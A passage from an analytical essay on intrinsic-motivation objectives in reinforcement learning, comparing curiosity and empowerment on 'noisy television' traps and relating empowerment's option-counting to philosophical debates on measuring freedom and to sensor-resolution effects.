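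The slowdown affected two versions of curiosity, including one that should have been resistant because it predicts only *inverse-dynamics features*, the aspects of an observation that help identify the agent's last action. These features can leave out a screen that flickers by itself, but they can't safely leave out one that changes on command, because the change reveals the action.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, trace the problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991 and focus on noise that the agent itself triggers. They gave agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders an extra action that replaced the next frame with random pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The noise trapped agents that used curiosity with inverse-dynamics features. It also trapped agents that used random network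 distillation (RND), in which a network learns to imitate another network with fixed random weights and the agent earns a reward wherever the imitation is poor. The paper's own agent kept exploring because it predicts how much of its error is due to randomness and subtracts that part from its reward.

They also found a naturally occurring noisy television in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through a maze, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back. A curious agent learned to keep driving in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would go off. It covered much less of the maze, but its score went up because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' noise-resistant agent saw more of the maze but scored lower.

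### Triggered noise in experiments since 2025

Recent experiments have also mostly used triggered noise. They all test curiosity and related exploration methods, not empowerment, so they show how serious a problem the second television is for the agents it was designed to challenge.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) rewards an agent for *learning progress*, which is how much its prediction error has fallen since the last update of its model. Random pictures never become easier to predict, so they give no reward. One test used a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states. In one variant, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels at every step. In another, standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The learning-progress agent visited more states than any other agent in both variants, averaging 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the triggered photographs.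 In the maze without noise, a different agent visited the most states, with 1,276.

A second test used a car in a valley, with the possible positions and speeds divided into 100 bins. Hou and colleagues added a control that, when activated, froze the car and replaced its sensor readings with random numbers. They compared seven methods, including these five:

| Method | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with triggered noise | Relative drop |
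|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Inverse-dynamics curiosity lost the most, as expected if it cannot ignore noise that the agent itself triggers. The lead of learning progress over model disagreement could be luck, because each method had only five runs and the learning-progress results varied by about 15 points either way. In a version of the Atari game Space Invaders where idling brought up a random photograph, learning progress lost 3.9 per cent of its score, while the method that had done best in the normal version scored nothing.

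In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) built the most explicit version of the second television. The agent fully controlled when the distracting picture refreshed but not what it showed. In three grid-world tasks, the agent triggered the change with the action for dropping objects, which had no effect on the task. This randomly recoloured the floor, or an orb in the task where the floor had to stay recognisable. The agents received no reward for solving the tasks, and the researchers counted how often they did so anyway. Five of the seven methods fell to nearly zero successes on all three tasks.

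The two methods that survived use an ensemble of five models and reward the agent where the models disagree. After enough random colours, all five models predict the same average, so they stop disagreeing even though each is still wrong every time. Joseph and colleagues' new method also discounts disagreement that earlier steps of the same planned route have already covered, and it solved more tasks than the older ensemble method in every noisy grid world. Results were more mixed on two tasks with simulated robots. When a robot ant could recolour the walls of its maze, four methods stalled near their starting point. In a puzzle with nine buttons, the distraction did much less damage, and one method improved, for reasons Joseph and colleagues could not explain.

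None of these studies tested an agent that maximises empowerment, but we can calculate how much empowerment the triggers would add. In the valley, random sensor readings add at most one new outcome, "noise", to the states the car can already reach. If it can reach 100 states, its empowerment rises from log₂ 100 to at most log₂ 101, an increase of 0.014 bits. An empowerment maximiser would therefore have little reason to use this control, even though it reduced the coverage of inverse-dynamics curiosity by six-sevenths. Recolouring the floor adds more, because the rest of the view stays intact and the agent can reach every position with the floor recoloured or not. But one blind use still adds no more than one bit, and the agent can gain that bit anywhere, so it has no reason to stay in one place.

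### A remote with a thousand channels

The third television has a remote with ten number keys. Three key presses select one of 10³ = 1,000 channels, and each channel always shows the same picture, different from all others. Choosing all channels equally often makes the picture as uncertain as before, but now the key presses determine it completely:

I(A; S′) = log₂ 1,000 − 0 ≈ 9.97 bits

That is almost as much as ten independent switches, and it requires nothing of the pictures except that the sensors can tell them apart.

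A channel doesn't have to show the same picture each time, as long as the picture reveals the channel. Gregor and colleagues built such a display, in which an agent saw two handwritten digits side by side and had five actions: raise or lower the first digit by one, raise or lower the second, or do nothing. The digits wrapped around, so raising 9 gave 0. The agent controlled only which digits appeared, while the environment picked the handwriting at random from 60,000 samples. No digit is more than five steps from any other, so ten actions are just enough to reach all 100 pairs.

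The agent obtained 4.6 nats (6.6 bits), almost the maximum of ln 100. The display can show 60,000² images, or about 31.7 bits. Roughly 25 of those bits describe the handwriting, and the agent received no reward for them. It worked out which part of the picture it controlled without being told what a digit is. This is an impressive demonstration that empowerment ignores noise, but the agent also received a large reward for changing numbers on a screen.

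A curious agent would soon stop getting reward from the remote. Each channel surprises it at first, but once its model has learned which keys lead to which picture, it gives the right picture a probability of 1 and the reward is −log 1 = 0. Hou and colleagues observed this fading in a simpler test, where one type of image was always followed by an exact copy of itself. The learning-progress reward for that type was close to zero after about 150 training steps. Empowerment doesn't fade, because it measures what the agent could do next, not what it has yet to learn. The remote always gives the agent 9.97 bits of empowerment, even if the agent never changes the channel.

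The two objectives therefore go wrong with different televisions:

| Television with 1,000 pictures | Empowerment | Curiosity reward after all possible learning |
|---|---|---|
| Random pictures | 0 bits | 9.97 bits at every step |
| Button for a random new picture | 1 bit | 9.96 bits for every press |
| Remote with fixed channels | 9.97 bits | 0 bits |

Gregor and colleagues' display comes close to testing a television with a remote control, but the agent had nothing more useful to do there. The experiment therefore shows that empowerment rewards control over the pictures, but not whether the agent would neglect something useful to get it.

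In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents the task of crossing a four-room maze of 11 by 11 cells, and added a third dimension in which the agents could move freely. This dimension was fully controllable but useless, because the start and the goal were both on the bottom level. An agent driven by RND and a reward at the goal explored about 65 per cent of the 1,331 cells, while another that always heads for whatever currently looks most like the goal explored about 40 per cent. When Bastankhah and colleagues instead made one room noisy, with a random reading the agents could not influence, the figures were 91 and 36 per cent, and the RND agent spent two to four times as long in that room as the other agent.

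Neither of these agents maximised empowerment, and the first result shows only that novelty-seeking agents look around in useless places, not that they stay there. The design would also be a poor test of empowerment, because an agent with time to reach every cell can use the eleven levels wherever it stands. They add at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits, and they add the same amount everywhere, so they give the agent no reason to prefer any particular spot.

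None of these experiments makes an empowerment maximiser choose between a remote and something useful. For now, the argument that it would choose the remote rests on the arithmetic and on Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' theorem about rooms and toggles, which has the same structure. A direct test would be easy to set up, with the remote in one room, a smaller number of outcomes that matter to a later task in another, and a door that locks behind the agent. The agent would very likely go to the remote if it had learned to estimate each room's empowerment correctly.

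### Useful choices that sometimes fail

Subtracting noise protects empowerment from random screens, but it has a cost. Some valuable choices are noisy too, and empowerment marks them down.

Imagine a pilot with one load of food and two villages below, one of which is starving. The pilot can aim for either village, but 20 per cent of the time the wind carries the load to the other one. This is a binary choice that misfires one time in five, and its capacity is

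1 − h(0.2) = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits

where h is again the entropy of a biased coin. A reliable lamp switch carries 1 bit, so an agent that maximises empowerment would rather have the switch than the aeroplane. It would take four such aeroplanes, with independent winds, to outweigh one lamp.

The score also falls faster than the usefulness does:

| Misfire rate | Chance of feeding the right village | Capacity |
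|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 20% | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 30% | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| 40% | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

A pilot who drops the food without aiming is right half of the time. Aiming improves on that by 20 percentage points if the misfire rate is 30 per cent, and by 10 points if it is 40 per cent. The benefit halves, but the capacity falls to about a quarter. When the benefit is small, capacity is roughly proportional to its square, so slightly improving the odds, as much of medicine and public policy does, adds almost nothing to empowerment.

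A defender of empowerment can fairly reply that unreliable control *is* worth less than reliable control, and that capacity reflects this correctly in one sense. If either village is equally likely to be the starving one, Fano's inequality limits the success rate at 0.28 bits to 80 per cent, which is exactly what the pilot achieves. Capacity therefore accurately measures how reliably the pilot can pick an outcome, but it doesn't measure what is at stake. The lamp scores higher because empowerment compares the two choices on reliability alone.

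Some of the penalty for noise comes from the way empowerment was first defined, using sequences of actions that the agent carries out blindly. Gregor and colleagues show how much this can distort the ranking of places with an example in which a narrow corridor leads to an open square coloured like a chessboard. Only left and right are safe on one colour, and only up and down on the other. A wrong move traps the agent for a long time, and moves sometimes fail at random. An agent that acts blindly soon loses track of which colour it is on and makes a wrong move. Its measured empowerment in the square is therefore low, and falls as the horizon gets longer, so it prefers to stay in the corridor. An agent that observes where it is can cross the square safely, and its empowerment there grows roughly quadratically with the horizon.

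The effect is large even without traps. On the four-room grid, with random pushes added after each step, blind behaviour over 25 steps gave the equivalent of 4.7 reachable states (2.2 bits), while behaviour that reacts to the pushes gave 45.9 (5.5 bits). Gregor and colleagues compare blind measurement to crossing a city with every step planned in advance, and conclude that nobody should use it, even to measure empowerment.

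The remedy works when the agent can correct its course. The pilot has only one load and cannot steer it after releasing it, so the choice stays at 0.28 bits however the pilot reacts.

### A television or a workshop

Both kinds of error matter when an agent has to choose where to settle. Suppose one room contains a television and another contains a workshop where the agent can reliably make any of eight useful things. The workshop gives the agent log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, so an agent that maximises empowerment will prefer it to the random screen (0 bits) and to a single press of the button (1 bit). Neither of these televisions supports an objection here. But the agent will leave the workshop for the remote, which gives it 9.97 bits, and would do so even if the workshop could make 999 products.

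Now suppose the tools are poor. An attempt to make a particular thing succeeds 40 per cent of the time and otherwise produces one of the other seven at random. The workshop's capacity drops to

3 − h(0.4) − 0.6 log₂ 7 ≈ 0.34 bits

which is less than the button's 1 bit. The random screen still loses, as it would to any workshop with a capacity above zero. But the agent now prefers a button that swaps one meaningless picture for another, and gives up a 40 per cent chance of making whatever someone turns out to need.

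## Why empowerment cannot tell good options from bad ones

Television pictures and toggle patterns are merely worthless, but other outcomes do harm, and empowerment scores harmful outcomes exactly as it scores good ones. If someone replaced each good outcome an agent can bring about with a terrible one, the agent's empowerment would not change.

### Renaming the outcomes

The proof takes only a few lines. Let f be a rule that replaces each outcome with another and never uses the same replacement twice. After any action, the replacement is exactly as likely as the original outcome was. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on what they are probabilities of, so

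H(f(S′)) = H(S′)

H(f(S′) | A) = H(S′ | A)

Mutual information is the difference between these two quantities, so I(A; f(S′)) = I(A; S′). This holds for every way of choosing the actions, so the maximum is also the same.

The pilot in the earlier example aims a load of food at one of two villages and hits the wrong one 20 per cent of the time. If the load is a bomb instead and the error rate is the same, the chance of feeding the starving village drops from 80 per cent to zero, but the capacity is still 0.28 bits.

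Empowerment changes only if outcomes merge or split, or if actions bring them about more or less reliably. It does not depend on what the outcomes mean. Klyubin and colleagues saw this as a strength, but it also means that empowerment cannot be used to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Computing empowerment more accurately would not help, because even its exact value has this limitation.

### Sixteen wall colours

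Suppose a prisoner in a locked cell can set the walls to any of 16 colours, while a free person can leave a house or stay in it. If each makes one choice, the prisoner has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of empowerment and the free person has log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so an agent that maximises empowerment would choose the prisoner's situation.

This case differs from the toggle board because the prisoner might have a favourite colour, so excluding variables that nobody cares about would not help. The prisoner cares a little about the colour and a great deal about getting out, and empowerment cannot represent that difference.

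Unlocking the cell gives the prisoner 17 possible outcomes: the 16 colours and being outside. This raises empowerment from 4 to 4.09 bits, as would adding a seventeenth colour. An assistant that maximises the prisoner's empowerment would therefore be indifferent between handing over the key and adding one colour, and would prefer adding two colours to either.

### What a longer horizon adds

A defender of empowerment can reply that a one-step horizon is too short. Someone who leaves the house can go on to many other places, while the prisoner will still be looking at walls. A longer horizon counts these later options, and it penalises death because a dead agent has no options.

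To test the first part of this reply, suppose that the free person steps out onto an open plain like the infinite grid in Klyubin and colleagues' first example and does not go back inside. At each later step, the person can move to one of four neighbouring cells or stand still. The prisoner can change the colour at every step. The table gives both people's empowerment in bits, first counting only the final state and then counting whole histories, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do:

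| Steps | Prisoner, final state | Free person, final state | Prisoner, whole history | Free person, whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.58 | 8 | 2.81 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.70 | 16 | 7.29 |
| 10 | 4 | 7.51 | 40 | 21.22 |

The reply works if empowerment is measured over final states. The walls can only end up in one of 16 colours, however often the prisoner changes them, and the free person overtakes the prisoner at four steps. If empowerment is measured over whole histories, the free person never catches up, because the prisoner chooses among 16 colours at every step and the free person chooses among at most five moves.

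Even when empowerment counts only final states, whether it ranks the free person above the prisoner depends on how much the prisoner can change. If the prisoner can colour each of the four walls separately, there are 16⁴ = 65,536 final states, or 16 bits, and the free person needs 182 steps to exceed that. More importantly, the renaming proof holds at every horizon, so a prison camp with the same layout as the open plain always offers the same empowerment, whatever the guards do to the people in it.

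Empowerment does penalise death, but not always by much. Suppose that a place kills the agent with probability q, whatever the agent does, and otherwise lets it choose freely among N outcomes. The outcome then reveals the agent's choice completely with probability 1 − q and reveals nothing otherwise, so the capacity is

(1 − q) log₂ N

A safe cell with 12 colours offers 3.58 bits of empowerment. A cell with 16 colours and a 10 per cent risk of death offers 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 bits, so an agent that maximises empowerment accepts the risk for four more colours. If the safe cell offered only one bit, the agent would accept any risk of death below 75 per cent for the 16 colours. A longer horizon doesn't make the agent more cautious if the number of bits grows in the same proportion in both cells.

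The reply is right that many bad things, such as death, imprisonment, serious injury and poverty, are bad partly because they close off options. Empowerment registers these harms if the horizon is long enough. But it can miss pain, grief and humiliation, which can leave a person's options intact, and harm to others, which can leave the agent's options intact, as in the case of the pilot with the bombs.

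### An interface that reliably does the wrong thing

Renaming can also do harm when all the original outcomes remain available, if it connects a person's actions to the wrong ones. Suppose a lift has an "up" button and a "down" button, and half of its passengers want to go up and half want to go down. The lift obeys 90 per cent of the time and otherwise doesn't move. If an electrician swaps the wires, pressing "up" sends the lift down and pressing "down" sends it up. The lift responds as reliably as before, but nobody gets where they want to go.

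Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this and give an example with the same numbers. They show that the problem affects even goal revelation, the information that an episode provides about the person's goal, which sits between attainment and empowerment in their chain of inequalities. Before the swap, the lift's movement identifies the goal nine times in ten and reveals nothing the tenth time, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. After the swap, an observer who knows about the wiring and sees the lift go down can tell that the passenger wanted to go up. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but attainment has fallen from 90 per cent to zero. The lower bound that they derive from attainment also falls, from 0.53 bits to zero.

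The proof resembles the one for empowerment. Each goal has a distribution over the trajectories that follow when the person pursues it. Scrambling the interface only reassigns these distributions among the goals. If all goals are equally likely, this does not change the average over the distributions, so goal revelation cannot change. But if nobody pursuing one goal ever attained another by accident before the scrambling, the person can now attain only goals that kept their original distributions.

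With four goals, there are 24 ways to wire the interface, and at the same 90 per cent reliability each gives 1.8 bits of goal revelation. One wiring serves all four goals, six serve two, eight serve one and nine serve none. An assistant that maximises goal revelation has no reason to prefer one wiring over another. If it picked one at random, people would attain their goals 22.5 per cent of the time on average.

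Effective empowerment also fails to distinguish good options from bad ones. A passenger who always presses the button for the desired direction has 0.9 bits of influence whether or not the wires are crossed, even though crossed wires send the passenger the wrong way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that a quantity cannot guarantee any level of goal attainment if it stays the same when goals are swapped.

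Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' result assumes that the person keeps behaving as before, but people learn. A passenger who has gone the wrong way once will press the other button next time, and attainment returns to 90 per cent. The harm therefore lasts only until the person has worked out the new wiring, although even one mistake could be serious if the button is an emergency brake.

Some interfaces take much longer to learn than others, even when they can carry the same amount of information. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, consider a keyboard with randomly shuffled letters. Each key still produces exactly one letter, so keystrokes can carry as much information as before. For 26 letters, the capacity is log₂ 26 ≈ 4.70 bits per keystroke for every one of the roughly 4 × 10²⁶ possible layouts, including the familiar one.

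Reddy and colleagues wanted to train interfaces for people whose goals are unknown, for example to translate muscle signals into the movements of an artificial limb. They needed a score that could tell a good layout from a shuffled one, and proposed that people give noisier commands when an interface confuses them. Their score therefore adds a second term to the information that flows from command to next state:

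score = I(command; next state | current state) + I(current state; command)

The added term is the overall variety of the commands minus their randomness in a given situation. Penalizing randomness alone would not work, because an interface could eliminate it by driving people to give up and send the same command every time. The added term and the original one sum to the mutual information between the command and the transition from one state to the next.

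In 540,000 examples of people typing, controlling simulated robots and playing video games, the score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with actual success. In each of the five domains, the interface with the highest score was also the most successful. Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people steer a cursor with a distorted mouse. The participants reached their targets faster with an interface trained on the score alone for less than 30 minutes than with a random interface.

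This is good evidence that confusion reveals something about whether an interface works. But the score depends on how people react, not on whether they succeed. A passenger who confidently presses the wrong button every time still sends clear commands. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest directly measuring whether people attain their goals. This detects a scrambled interface without assuming anything about noise, but it requires a list of possible goals and a model of how the person pursues them.

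Scrambling is harmless to an agent that learns and numbers its own skills. "Skill 3" could mean walking left or walking right, because the number had no meaning before the agent assigned it. Scrambling does matter for a person's goals, because the person already means something by them.

Learning solves the lift problem and, with more effort, the keyboard problem, but it doesn't help the prisoner, who can know exactly which colour each switch produces and still be unable to get out. Economists and philosophers have debated cases like the prisoner's for decades in arguments about how to measure freedom.

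### Counting options as a measure of freedom

In this literature, an option set contains everything a person can have simply by choosing it, and the task is to say which of two sets offers more freedom. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu gave the best-known answer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms that a ranking by freedom might satisfy:

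- *Indifference between no-choice situations.* All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
- *Simple expansion monotonicity.* Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- *Strong independence.* Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only transitive ranking that satisfies all three is the one that ranks sets by the number of options they contain. (In a transitive ranking, if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C.) In a world without chance, empowerment ranks option sets the same way, so the theorem is also an argument for empowerment from premises that look harmless.

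The prisoner example shows how the proof works. By indifference, a cell that is always blue offers as much freedom as having to leave the house. By independence, adding a red cell to both sides keeps them equal, so {blue, red} offers as much as {leave, red}. By indifference again, a red cell offers as much as having to stay in the house, and adding leaving to both sides shows that {leave, red} offers as much as {leave, stay}. So {blue, red} offers as much freedom as {leave, stay}, and with a third colour the prisoner counts as having more freedom than someone who can choose whether to leave the house.

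The general proof has the same structure. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of the field, first shows by induction that sets of equal size are equally free. For sets with one option, this follows from indifference. Suppose it holds for sets of n options, and consider two sets with n + 1. If they share an option, we remove it from both. The remaining sets have n options each, so they are equally free, and by independence they are still equally free when we add the shared option back. If they share nothing, we replace one option in the second set with one from the first. The new set shares an option with each of the original two, so it is as free as either, and by transitivity the original two are equally free.

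If A has more options than B, some part of A is as large as B and therefore offers equal freedom. By simple expansion, adding a second option to a single one increases freedom, and by independence, so does adding an option to a larger set. Adding the rest of A to that part, one option at a time, increases freedom at each step, so A offers more freedom than B.

### Cars, trains and hopping home

Pattanaik and Xu themselves found the result too naive. They noticed that a choice between a blue car and a train seems to offer more freedom than one between a blue car and a red car, although both sets have two options.

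The independence axiom is at fault here. A person who can only take the train and a person who can only take the blue car both have no choice, so we can grant that they are equally free. If both then get the option of a red car, the train passenger gains a new way of travelling, but the driver gains only a new colour. How much an option adds depends on what is already available, which independence rules out. For the same reason, a traveller who already has the train and the blue car gains very little from the red car, even though it raises the number of options from two to three and empowerment by 0.58 bits.

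*Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* (Garnett, 2015) compares a fridge with 50 identical cans of Coke to one with 500. If the sensors can tell the cans apart, the fuller fridge offers an extra 3.32 bits of empowerment. Another of its examples is a state that allows only heterosexual marriage but lets couples choose from a large range of fonts for the certificate.

The political philosopher Ian Carter has argued that the number of options a person has is a good approximation of their variety. If a shop sells one brand of washing powder, its customers can wash their clothes. A second brand lets them take a different box off the shelf but do little else they couldn't do before. So a measure that counts everything an option makes possible should give the second brand much less weight than the first.

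This is close to the argument for a longer horizon, and it has similar limits. Garnett points out that Carter's formula counts combinations of actions, so washing clothes with one brand of detergent and with another count separately. Carter accepted this criticism and blamed the formula. Garnett adds a case that no revision of the formula would fix. One restaurant offers fifty different kinds of wine and another offers fifty merlots, all at the same price and strength. The first list has more variety, but drinking a Chianti leads to nothing that drinking a merlot doesn't.

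Simply adding options causes problems too. Suppose someone whose only option is to walk home is also allowed to hop home on one leg. Their empowerment rises from zero to one bit, but the economist Amartya Sen's work suggests that the new option adds nothing to their freedom in any sense that matters, since they would never use it.

Sen mainly objected to indifference between no-choice situations, the principle that people with only one option are all equally free. He found it absurd to say that someone who must hop home is as free as someone who must walk home, when the first would much rather walk. The objection also applies to larger sets. A choice among three terrible options doesn't seem to offer as much freedom as a choice among three excellent ones, but both sets score three if we count options and 1.58 bits if we measure empowerment.

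Indifference is the renaming property for a single option, so replacing the only thing a person can have with something else makes no difference. Independence extends this to sets of any size. Anyone who thinks that three excellent options are better than three terrible ones has to reject one of these axioms, and with it the theorem.

*Ranking Sets of Objects* distinguishes how much freedom a set offers from how much that freedom is worth. A defender of the count can use this distinction to reply that Sen's objection is about worth, and that three terrible options may offer as much freedom as three excellent ones, though that freedom is worth less. This is a coherent position about the word "freedom", but it does not justify using a count to decide which situation is better to be in, as an agent that maximises empowerment does.

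### Counting what a reasonable person might choose

Another way to answer Sen is to count only some of the options. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested this nearly a decade before Pattanaik and Xu's theorem. They start from all the preferences that a reasonable person might have in someone's position. An option is *significant* if at least one of these preferences ranks it above every other available option. Adding a significant option increases freedom, and adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged.

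This deals with hopping, since no reasonable person would rather hop than walk. It also deals with a second can of Coke if everyone is indifferent between the cans. But Jones and Sugden also wanted to keep indifference between no-choice situations, and they proved that this is impossible if there are two options that every reasonable person ranks in the same order. Walking and hopping will do:

- Adding walking to {hop} increases freedom, because walking is significant.
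- {hop} and {walk} offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Adding hopping to {walk} changes nothing, because hopping is insignificant.

So {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop}, but {hop} offers as much as {walk}, and {walk} offers as much as {walk, hop}. These three claims contradict each other. One way out is to accept Sen's point that {walk} is better than {hop}. Sugden later questioned whether adding a significant option always helps. If a person faces a hard choice among three good options, adding a fourth that is obviously better leaves them less to think about. That may be a loss for someone who values choice as an exercise of judgement, but the person is still better off with the fourth option.

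Pattanaik and Xu returned to the problem in 1998 with two new ways of counting. One counts the options in a set that are best, or tied for best, according to at least one reasonable preference. The other also compares the two sets and removes an option if every reasonable person would prefer something in the other set. The table applies both to the examples, assuming that reasonable people disagree about colours, about cars and trains, about leaving and staying, and about which of the three terrible or three excellent options is best, but that they all prefer freedom to a cell:

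| Comparison | All options | Options that are best for someone | Options left after comparing the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 wall colours against leaving or staying | 16 to 2 | 16 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Hopping against walking | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Three terrible options against three excellent ones | 3 to 3 | 3 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Two cars against a car and a train | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |

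Asking which options someone might choose from within a set doesn't resolve the prisoner's case, because every colour is somebody's favourite. Only comparing sets gives the right answer in the first three cases, because it uses the fact that everyone would rather be free. Neither method accounts for two cars being nearly the same option.

The reasonable-preference approach supports a plain count of options when every possible preference is reasonable. Every option is then somebody's favourite, no option is worse than the alternatives for everyone, and both of the new counts equal the number of options. *Notes on Effective Freedom* describes a related family of rankings with Pattanaik and Xu's count at one end. At the other end, only one preference is possible, and a set is as good as its best option. In between, the ranking depends on which preferences people might have, a question David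 Kreps had already studied in connection with uncertain future tastes.

So counting options is right if one has no idea which outcomes are good and takes a preference for a blue cell over freedom as seriously as the reverse. Someone who knows even a little about which outcomes are good should use a different ranking. One also can't simply add preferences to the count afterwards. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* proves that combining the two, as Sen suggested, gives a transitive ranking only if the person's preferences already agree with the freedom ranking wherever that ranking applies.

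### Freedom as valuable whatever the options are

Carter rejects the idea that a measure of freedom should depend on preferences at all. In *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021), an interview about his work, he starts by observing that people argue about whether one society is freer than another or whether everyone should have equal freedom. Such arguments make sense only if freedom has what he calls *non-specific value*, which doesn't depend on the value of the particular things a person is free to do. A measure that gave extra weight to good options would partly measure how good those options are. We could then say everything we wanted to say by talking about those particular goods, and wouldn't need to talk about how much freedom people have.

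Garnett collects reasons why freedom would be valuable in this way, many of them from John Stuart Mill. For example, we may be wrong about which options are good, and people may discover better ways of living if they can experiment. These reasons are serious, and they apply to machines that guess at human goals as much as to governments.

But these reasons for wanting options support having varied options more than having many. Garnett imagines someone who is sure that the blue car is the best way to travel but wants a second option in case this is a mistake. The train is a better backup than the red car. Similarly, fifteen spare colours protect the prisoner against being wrong about blue but not against being wrong about the cell.

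Garnett nevertheless wants to keep a pure count of options as one of three components, alongside their variety and specific value, because judgements of variety depend on people's interests. A choice between becoming a poet and becoming a baseball pitcher seems more varied than one between two positions in a baseball team, but only because we sort careers by what people do in them. Someone who sorted them by first letter would put poets and pitchers together. A count partly protects against relying too much on one way of sorting. Its proper weight depends on how strong the reasons for neutrality are, which Garnett leaves to further argument.

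Sugden objects that counting isn't neutral either, because someone has to decide what counts as one action or as more change. Carter measures freedom by the physical changes a person could make to the world, and Sugden asks why physics should have priority over, say, biology or art. Carter replies that a measure's definition can be free of values even if the reasons for choosing it are ethical. This is a good reply to the charge that no measure is possible. But Carter also concedes that somebody has to choose the measure for a reason, and somebody likewise has to choose the outcomes used in the formula for empowerment.

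Of these replies, only Carter's saves a measure that ignores the quality of the options without requiring every preference to be reasonable, and it does not save a simple count. Carter argues that Pattanaik and Xu's axioms confuse freedom, choice and freedom of choice. He prefers to add up the combinations of actions that nobody prevents a person from performing, weighted by how likely they are to be available. More importantly, his measure covers only how much freedom someone has, and he holds that the value of particular freedoms matters as well. He could therefore grant that the prisoner's 16 colours outnumber the free person's two options and still say that the free person is better off. An agent that maximises empowerment would choose the cell because it has only the number of options to go by.

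## What counts as a different outcome: sensors, resolution and trained agents

Splitting one outcome into several can raise empowerment, although renaming outcomes does not change it. Suppose a lamp has a dimmer with 256 settings. If the only sensor reports "light" or "dark", there are two distinguishable outcomes, and the dimmer gives its user 1 bit of empowerment. A sensor that distinguishes all 256 levels raises this to 8 bits without making the lamp any more useful for reading.

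A new sensor can also reverse a ranking. The workshop with eight useful products offers 3 bits, so an agent that maximises empowerment prefers it to the lamp when the lamp's sensor is coarse. With the fine sensor, the lamp's dimmer offers more than 3 bits, so the agent will leave the workshop to use it.

In general, if f is a rule that merges some of the outcomes, then

I(A; f(S′)) ≤ I(A; S′)

because a less detailed report of the outcome cannot carry more information about the action. More detailed sensors therefore never lower empowerment. They raise it only if the agent has some control over the added detail, which is why Gregor and colleagues' agent gained nothing from the handwriting of its digits. In a world without chance, splitting each of N outcomes into k versions that the agent can choose between adds log₂ k bits, whether or not anybody cares which version occurs.

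### A box that the agent can push but not see

Salge and colleagues describe an early experiment that varied what the agent could sense. The agent moves around a grid with a box in the middle and can push the box by walking into it. If the sensor detects only the agent's position, empowerment is the same everywhere, as on an empty grid. If it also detects the box's position, empowerment is higher near the box, because two routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places.

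The experiment used a horizon of five steps, but two are enough to show the effect. An agent standing next to the box can end up in 13 different cells, as it could anywhere else on the grid, which gives log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits if it can't sense the box. It can reach three of those cells either with the box in its old place or with the box pushed away, so an agent that senses the box has 16 distinguishable outcomes, or 4 bits. The actions change the world in the same ways whether or not the agent senses the box, but an empowerment maximiser walks up to the box if it can sense it and ignores it otherwise.

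If the box is too heavy to push, it blocks the way and the agent can reach only 11 cells. Its empowerment is then 3.46 bits, whether or not its sensor detects the box.

### When sensors are too good

Salge and colleagues warn that giving an agent the best available sensors can make empowerment useless as a guide. Suppose the agent in the ten-by-ten maze also remembers every action it has taken, and this memory counts as part of its sensor reading. Each sequence of actions now leads to a different reading. With five actions and five steps there are 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, so empowerment is 11.6 bits in every cell, including one with walls on all sides. Empowerment identified the well-connected cells when the agent had only the ordinary position sensor, but it no longer does. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because agents that know everything and can do everything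 no longer see any structure in the world.

For quantities that vary continuously, such as position or brightness, empowerment can even be infinite. A real number has infinitely many digits, so an agent that could set a position exactly, and read it back exactly, could store any amount of information in it. Noise keeps the figure finite. If an agent can place a cup along a line with a variance of P, and the sensor's error has a variance of N, a standard result for bell-shaped noise gives

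E = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

Suppose the cup's position has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. A sensor with a typical error of 1 centimetre gives 3.33 bits of information about the position, one with an error of 1 millimetre gives 6.64 bits, and one with an error of 0.1 millimetres gives 9.97 bits. Each tenfold improvement adds about log₂ 10 bits, as much as multiplying the number of choices by ten would, but someone who just wants the cup within reach gains nothing from precision finer than 1 centimetre.

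Simulated worlds often have no noise, so researchers have to add some or divide the readings into bins. How they do this can create differences that don't exist in the world. Suppose the sensor rounds positions to the nearest whole number, and the agent can move 0.2 to the left or right. At position 1.0, both moves give a reading of 1, so empowerment is zero. At 1.5, they give readings of 1 and 2, so empowerment is one bit. An agent that maximises empowerment would move to a rounding boundary, although every point on the line offers the same movements.

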